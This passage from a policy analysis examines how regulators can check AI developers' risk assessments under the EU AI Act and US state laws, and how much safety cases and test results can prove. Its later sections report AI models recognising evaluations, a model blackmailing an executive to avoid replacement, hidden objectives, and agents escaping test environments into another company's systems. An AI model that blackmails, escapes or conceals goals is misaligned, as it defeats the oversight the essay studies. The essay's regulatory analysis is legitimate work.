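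Regulators could test auditors more directly by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A labour agency could give an auditor 20 realistic payrolls, each with an unjustified pay gap planted in it. The agency would then know the right answer, which it would not with real payrolls. If the auditor found five of the gaps, the agency could estimate that it detects about 25% of such gaps, although with only 20 trials the true rate could easily be 10% or 45%. The agency would also need to include some payrolls with no unjustified gap, to catch auditors that reported one everywhere. But auditors might learn to find the kinds of faults the agency plants and still be poor at finding those it has not thought of.

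## What must AI developers analyse by law, and what can authorities test?

Companies that build advanced AI models run most of the tests that others use to judge those models. The European Union and several US states now require these companies to analyse the risks of their models or to publish how they analyse them. The laws usually let the company choose its method, as OFCCP did with pay analyses, but they differ in what officials can do if they doubt the result.

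| Law | Required analysis | Who chooses the method | Who receives it | What the authority can examine | Maximum fine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model tests and a risk assessment | Developer, guided by a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office | Documents and the model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
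| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A check against the Act's requirements | Usually the provider | Authorities, on request | Documents and the system itself | Same | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Developer | The public, with some reports to the state | Published documents and the reports it receives | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
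| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Developer | The public and a state office | Published documents and the reports it receives | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this class by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

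Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

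The developer still has a lot of choice in how it tests a model. To find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might give the model a virology exam or compare how far novices get in a laboratory task with and without the model's help. A model could look dangerous on one test and harmless on the other. Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but Europe's standards bodies have not yet produced an official standard for these models.

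The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 supplies some of the missing detail. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Code lists risks that every signatory must consider, including loss of control over a model and help with chemical or biological weapons.

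Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not settle the question, because only an official standard creates a legal presumption in their favour (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole EU. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties in Article 55 and publish its view.

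This arrangement avoids the main fault of OFCCP's exemption because the Commission can still reject a poor analysis even if the developer followed the Code.

### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, officials who wanted to see a model needed its developer's cooperation. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered the agency access.

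Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises. It can also fine developers for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of the whole system, because the AI Office has to know what a model can do before it can judge whether the developer has met its duties.

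The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the board that represents the member states. It can then request access to the model through an API, which lets other software send the model questions, or through other means, including source code.

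Through an API alone, officials would see only the model's answers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted by the European Commission in July 2026, therefore specifies that access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to the computers that run it. Officials may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it.

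The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This matters because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them well. KPMG's staff gained a similar advantage when they obtained the list of audits that inspectors planned to examine.

The Commission chooses any outside experts who test on its behalf, and the developer can only object to them. When the Commission judges whether these experts are independent, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, because many of the people able to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one.

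If the Commission finds evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. In principle, then, it can repeat a developer's analysis on the same model, run tests the developer never tried, and act on what it finds.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies trained their models. The Commission did not name the recipients and left out some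 developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

After a series of accidents, the AI Office asked more specific questions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic afterwards reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In October the AI Office asked both companies about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, although the steps it described were requests for information. The Commission had by then found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's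 *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

In early November the AI Office again asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

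Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires the tests but does not require outsiders to do them, and Schwab and colleagues write that even the EU's detailed rules do not require third parties. The Code does call for signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so she can reasonably expect an answer from them, but a developer that has not signed could dispute the obligation.

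The published accounts up to early December describe only requests for information, so there is no evidence yet of how well the Commission can test a frontier model. This is not necessarily a failure. Under Article 92, the AI Office must try documents first when it checks compliance, and four months is a short time.

### High-risk systems that providers assess themselves

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the provider does this through "internal control", the procedure in *Annex VI* (Future of Life Institute). The provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and declares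 that the system complies.

The EU requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the provider has not applied official standards. AI in products like medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often involve outside assessment. New York City requires employers to hire an outside auditor for hiring software, but the audit covers much less than the EU's requirements.

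Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The official standards were late, and without them providers would have had to assess themselves against requirements that nobody had yet turned into specific tests.

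The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on the provider's own model. For these systems, its officials can enter offices, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in the US or China. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns an assessor, whom the provider pays directly. This removes the provider's choice of auditor, which was one of the problems in Gujarat, but the Omnibus has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings.

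### State laws in the US and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on developers to publish how they assess risk. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

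The developer writes its own framework and must follow it. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no official approves the rules or sends them back. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly used a weak test would probably not be liable. OFCCP faced much the same difficulty in its case against Oracle.

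Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die. They also send it summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company. These summaries are useful because such models may be more capable than anything on sale. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found no duty to report near misses. This gap matters because catastrophes are rare, so near misses are among the few events common enough for a regulator to learn from.

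New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $100 million by leaving a bad test result out of its report. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of getting caught were at least one in six. In California, the fine would not offset the gain even if the developer were certain to be caught, unless a court counted the omission as 100 separate violations. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might still deter the developer, and in the EU it would probably worry more about losing the market than about the fine.

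Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of both state laws on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who runs an institute that promotes independent audits, wants auditors to examine the whole company, not just one model at a time. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. California has also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent verification and AI auditors. Given what happened in Gujarat, the main questions about any such system are who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats some of the auditor's tests.

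The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. In Short and Toffel's study of self-policing, facilities were more likely to keep voluntary commitments when regulators watched them closely, which gives some reason for caution.

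### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. These include the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the US or China. The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and recorded each provision that called for measuring what an AI model or system does ("evaluation") or checking a claim about it ("verification"). A provision counted only if it specified who should check and what they should check, so a bare instruction to hold yearly audits was excluded.

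They found 136 such provisions in 16 jurisdictions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some allow either and are counted in both figures, so the two are not shares of a whole, and more than 16 provisions must be in neither. Many provisions assign assessment to a public authority or set up a testing institute without requiring anyone to submit to its tests.

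Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025. The other 130 are guidance, strategies and bills that may never pass. Independent checks mostly came from older fields of regulation. For example, Dubai's financial centre certifies AI systems through its data protection commissioner, and the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial firms to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers.

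The results of an analysis also tend to stay with whoever made it. In a separate count of provisions on systemic risk assessment, fewer than a quarter required anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly did not. This is less alarming where the assessor was itself an authority, as some were. But where the assessor is a developer, the law could require an analysis that the regulator never sees.

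The counts have several limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the shares do not represent all jurisdictions. Their data stop at 30 July 2026 and leave out defence. They counted sections of documents, so a long voluntary guide can outweigh a short binding law. Part of their framework comes from the EU's Act, which helps explain why the EU looks so complete in it.

They also studied what documents require rather than what organisations do. An expert on Japan told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a voluntary rule may have more force than it appears to. By contrast, an expert said Canada's voluntary code had little force because major frontier developers had not signed it.

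In a second survey with similar findings, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

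### Powers without capacity, and capacity without powers

A legal right to test a model is of little use to an authority that cannot carry out the test. The UK has nearly the opposite problem, because its AI Security Institute can test frontier models but has no statutory mandate. The Institute tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to break safeguards and measures how much the models help people with harmful tasks. But it tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change anything. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

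The AI Office has few people to do this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Office then sent requests to more than 30 companies, so even if none of those 40 tested models, there would be little more than one specialist for each company's answers. The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any money.

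Testing also takes computing power. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run cost $50, testing for one behaviour in one model would cost $150,000, and the developer might release a new version a few months later. The Commission can specify how fast a model must respond and ask for access to the computers that host it, so it could presumably run many tests on the developer's machines. The Commission has also promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

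Models that a company uses only internally are harder to regulate. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the July incidents. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a different view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Even if a court accepted this reading, the Commission could act only after the model had escaped. California would receive a summary of the developer's risk assessment earlier under SB 53, but it could not test the model.

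Lastly, officials need to know what result would count as a failure. The provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name 16 kinds of check, from safety testing to certification, but most of the provisions on safety testing give no benchmark or threshold. Only two mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and four, in just two jurisdictions, mention testing whether people can stop or override a system.

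Without an agreed threshold for acceptable risk, re-performing a developer's test can confirm the result but not whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and calls the risk acceptable. If the AI Office repeats the test and also gets 30%, it has confirmed the number, but it would still have to argue about whether the developer chose the right tasks and whether 30% is acceptable. A more basic doubt is how much any test of a model's behaviour can prove.

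### Should the law leave the method to developers?

The case for flexibility is stronger in AI than it was in pay. Employers have paid wages for centuries, and regression is an old technique. AI models, however, gain new abilities within months, so a test written into a statute could be useless before the statute took effect. The EU's experience supports this. It planned to rely on official standards for high-risk systems but had to postpone the rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

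Developers also have the models, the computers and the records. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A regulator with 40 specialists probably could not do a review of that size.

Outside testing has risks too. Virkkunen has said that independent evaluators, as well as developers, have lost control of agents, and the UK's institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its evaluation runs. Every extra organisation that tests a dangerous model is another place from which an agent could escape or a thief could steal the weights. This is a good reason to check outsiders' security and limit how many get full access, but not to deny it to all of them.

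One argument against flexibility is that developers have an interest in the result. A company that has spent billions on a model gains by releasing it early, and it chooses the tests, the threshold and the wording of the summary. German banks had a similar choice of method, and their estimates of risk were lower where a low estimate saved them money. No comparable measurement exists for AI developers, so the size of the bias is unknown, but they have the same kind of incentive.

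Management-based regulation assumes that an organisation knows its own operations better than any inspector could. The incidents of 2026 also weaken the case for relying on that knowledge. Anthropic's review shows how much a developer can find in its own records, but the company apparently carried it out only because of what had happened to OpenAI. Until then it did not know what its models had done. AI developers still know more than an inspector would, but that may not be enough if they too can miss an intrusion into someone else's systems.

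Flexibility may also encourage developers to change their paperwork rather than their models. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by Christoph that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, giving European customers a full set and others the minimum. If so, a duty to document might make little difference to the model. Iradukunda argues, by contrast, that signatories to the EU's Code would end up applying its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

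The field changes quickly, which is a good reason to let developers choose and update their tests, but a much weaker reason to let them withhold the results or to leave those results unchecked. A regulator can accept a new method each year and still ask for the full results, repeat a few of the tests and add some of its own. The Commission already has the legal power to do this for models on the EU market. If it did so for even two or three models a year, chosen partly at random, it would begin to learn how far it can trust the reports on the others.

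## What can a safety case prove to a regulator who cannot rerun its tests?

A regulator that tests two or three models a year has to judge the others by what their developers write about them. The most ambitious document of this kind is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", which it equates with posing no unacceptable risk.

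### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains a main claim divided into smaller ones, evidence for each, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claims.

For example, a company wants to sell an AI agent that organises customers' files. Its main claim is that the agent is safe enough for ordinary office use. It offers three smaller claims:

- The agent rarely tries to delete a file without permission. In 3,000 test tasks it never did.
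- If it does try, a filter blocks the deletion. Engineers tried 500 times to get past the filter and failed.
- If the filter fails, the customer can restore the file from a backup. Staff practised this successfully.

The argument is that a customer loses a file only if all three protections fail at once.

In sketches of possible AI safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a case should be a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, which would make it harder to check.

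### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain already required something similar of nuclear plants and large chemical works when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift apparently didn't know this and started the pump, and escaping gas caught fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought this the most likely cause. The platform had a written permit system to prevent such mistakes, but he found that staff routinely ignored it. Government inspectors had visited a few weeks earlier and noticed little wrong. Cullen considered their inspection too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

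In his 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster, Cullen recommended that each operator analyse the hazards of its own installation and submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running an installation until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. Cullen also wanted operators to audit their own safety management, and the regulator to review those audits, do some of its own and inspect the platforms. He did not intend the safety case to replace inspection, and he had good reason to want someone to check what crews actually did, because Piper Alpha's written permit system had not prevented the disaster.

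The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a pipe that carried very hot air from the engines. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, working with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

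Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss of the Nimrod for the government, reported in 2009 that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The Ministry's team gave the project to someone too junior and did not scrutinise the work. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

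A careful reader could have found some of these faults by reading the safety case, such as the number of hazards BAE had left unresolved. Other faults were harder to see on paper. The fire probably started in a compartment where BAE had rated the fire risk as tolerable because it considered a fuel leak there improbable. To challenge that rating, a reader needed either the maintenance records, which showed that Nimrods leaked fuel fairly often, or a look inside the aircraft to see how close the fuel was to the hot pipe.

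The Ministry's team could have arranged both. It had the aircraft, the records and an independent adviser, so a lack of access does not explain why nobody did the checking. Haddon-Cave also thought that safety cases in general had become too long and that organisations too often left them to outside consultants. He wanted short ones, written with the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

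### What a reader can find without access

A regulator who has only the document can still do useful work on the file-organising agent.

| Question | What a reader can find on paper | What takes access |
|---|---|---|
| Do the steps follow? | The backups only help if the agent can't delete them too | Whether it can |
| Is a hazard missing? | The agent might send a private file to a stranger | How often it does |
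| Does the evidence fit the claim? | 500 attacks on the filter prove little if they all used one trick | Whether other tricks work |
| Did the company run the tests? | Almost nothing | The original logs |
| Did it choose them fairly? | Obvious gaps, if the company lists the tasks | Tasks it tried and dropped |
| Did it report every result? | Inconsistent totals, if the company was careless | The complete record |

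A regulator can show that a safety case is bad much more easily than that it is good. It can reject a flawed argument without testing the model. Even if the argument is flawless, though, the regulator has to take the company's word for the facts, and a dishonest company could describe tests it never ran. A safety case is still better than the affidavits that OFCCP accepted from contractors, which did not have to include any findings.

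### How much do 3,000 clean tests prove?

Let *p* be the chance that the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in any one task. If the tests are independent, the chance that it makes no attempt in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

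Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 forbidden attempts daily. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean tests.

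The tests also have to be independent. The company might have written 30 tasks and run each 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the company has effectively done only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10%. A reader could spot this without rerunning the tests if the company described the tasks.

More importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. If 5% of customers' requests involve shared folders whose owners disagree about what to keep, and the company tested none of these, the 3,000 clean results put no limit on how often the agent fails on them. If it failed every time, its overall failure rate would be at least 5%, which is 50 times the limit the company reported.

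Selective reporting is nearly impossible to detect from a safety case alone. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A company that ran 20 sets of 3,000 tests, perhaps while adjusting the agent's instructions, would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one set with no failures. It could accurately report only that set, although the 60,000 tests together would include about 60 failures.

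### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a fuel pipe, may behave differently when an inspector is watching. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Later models may well do better.

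A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in a simulated company. One of them, Claude Opus 4, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. But the gap is large enough that a regulator should not assume a model behaves in use as it does in tests.

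The rule of three can take this into account. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the other tests count as evidence, so the limit becomes

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Limit after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

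Moderate recognition does little damage, which the company can offset by running more tests, but near-perfect recognition makes the tests worthless no matter how many it runs. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of *r*, which is hard to get because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

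### Can tests show that a model has no hidden objective?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) worry about a case close to the one in the last row of the table. A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquires in training and conceals. If the model conceals it throughout testing, its answers will be the same as those of a model without it, so a behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs, cannot tell the two apart. A regulator who put the chance of such a model at 5% before the tests should still put it at 5% after a clean result.

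Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments nevertheless treat such tests as evidence that a model is free of hidden objectives. To show this, they compare two things for each law or guideline. One is the access that a checker would need to judge the evidence that the law accepts. The other is the access that outside testers routinely get. They use a five-step scale devised by Casper and colleagues:

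1. asking the model questions and seeing its answers
2. also reading documents about it
3. seeing some of its internal workings
4. having its full weights and training data
5. testing it as a state body with legal powers

The study marks a law green if outsiders already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if outsiders lack it on any scale. It covers 21 documents, including four for comparison, such as a vetoed California bill. Three are red, 16 are amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, is partly green, because it mostly covers narrow properties that anyone can test from outside.

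Behavioural tests are often enough to check a company's claims about properties that outsiders can measure, such as whether its model's error rate is about the same for men and women. Tests can also prove that a model has an ability, because a model that breaks into a computer once has shown that it can. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder, since it may have held back during the tests or the testers may have prompted it badly.

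### How convincing is the argument?

If a model conceals a hidden objective perfectly, clean test results are no evidence that the objective is absent. But a model that recognises only 90% of tests would occasionally reveal its objective, so enough clean results would be real evidence against one. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how good models are at concealment. Developers can study this ability separately, although a model might conceal it too.

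The coding of laws is much weaker evidence. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are both coded as "answers plus documents", yet Article 55 is marked amber and SB 53 red. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 was one of only four rows, out of 21, that they checked against the original legal texts.

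The comparison also depends on how Seth and Sankarapu interpret each law. SB 53, for example, does not tell developers to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They infer that requirement from what they call the law's "implicit technical assumption." They acknowledge that many governments may have deliberately asked for a sound process rather than proof of a result. Their finding held when they changed the five most debatable rows, but this was almost guaranteed because they had already decided that outside testers could not establish the absence of a hidden objective under any of these laws.

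They based their measure of achievable access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a model's weights, which moves the EU up their scale. But they say access alone would not be enough, because researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

The paper is a position paper, and its logical argument is stronger than its count of laws. A safety case can also avoid the problem by making a different claim. Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a case in which the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and argues that monitoring and restrictions would stop it from doing serious harm. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question, since it limits the risk only while the restrictions hold. They are right, but a regulator usually cares more about whether the model can do harm than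 about its goals. Engineers can test the restrictions by attacking them, as they did with the filter in the file-organising example, but the model may still find a weakness they missed, as happened when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but stopped short of saying they should be required, and it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

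The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover this stage of training but not the later use of a model. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block it from going further. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. These records would help with questions that a reader cannot answer from the safety case alone, because an inspector arriving a year later could compare it with what happened.

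The reviewers would be OpenAI's own managers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and reports that each reviewer should be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is an improvement on the Nimrod, where everyone could easily assume that someone else had read the reports. But the reviewers would still work for the company that wants to train the model, and some would be responsible for its research.

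The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, only seven weeks after calling them an aspiration. It also wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review risk decisions, under a board committee's oversight. An outsider would have to read a safety case to know whether OpenAI had met its own standard or lowered it.

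### What can an outsider confirm about Claude Opus 5.5?

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains many of the same claims as a formal safety case, though it is not one. One claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "low".

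Anthropic based this rating on its August *Risk Report*, organised around eight numbered claims. Under the third, it argues that its models are very unlikely to have undiscovered severe misalignment that would affect their behaviour generally. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

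A reader can examine that structure without access by asking whether the four reasons are independent. If they are, and each has a 20% chance of missing a badly misaligned model, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time. If all four depend on models not recognising tests, the figure could be close to 20%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, but if models can recognise simulations, adding more scenarios would not make the four reasons more independent.

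The rating had been "very low" until that summer. Anthropic changed it because of what its models had done during cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its assessment, which the Nimrod's reviewers did not do. But nobody could have found these incidents by reading the earlier assessments, since Anthropic apparently did not yet know about them.

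A narrower conclusion in the Opus 5.5 card is easier to trace. Anthropic says its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. This matters because a company whose models greatly speed up its own research might reach dangerous capabilities before it has suitable safeguards. Anthropic adds that findings from external testing were "consistent with this determination".

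The external tester was METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It had access to Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days and used five tasks, including a limited version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

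METR states that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. So Anthropic's word "consistent" is accurate, but a hurried reader might think METR had confirmed the result. Anyone can see the difference by comparing METR's summary with the card.

An outsider can also repeat part of the work. Opus 5.5 is commercially available, so another laboratory could enter it in the same contest and compare its performance with METR's finding. A much better result would cast doubt on the conclusion. But this kind of test measures what the model can do in a set task, while Anthropic's claim is about how quickly hundreds of people and many computers are making progress.

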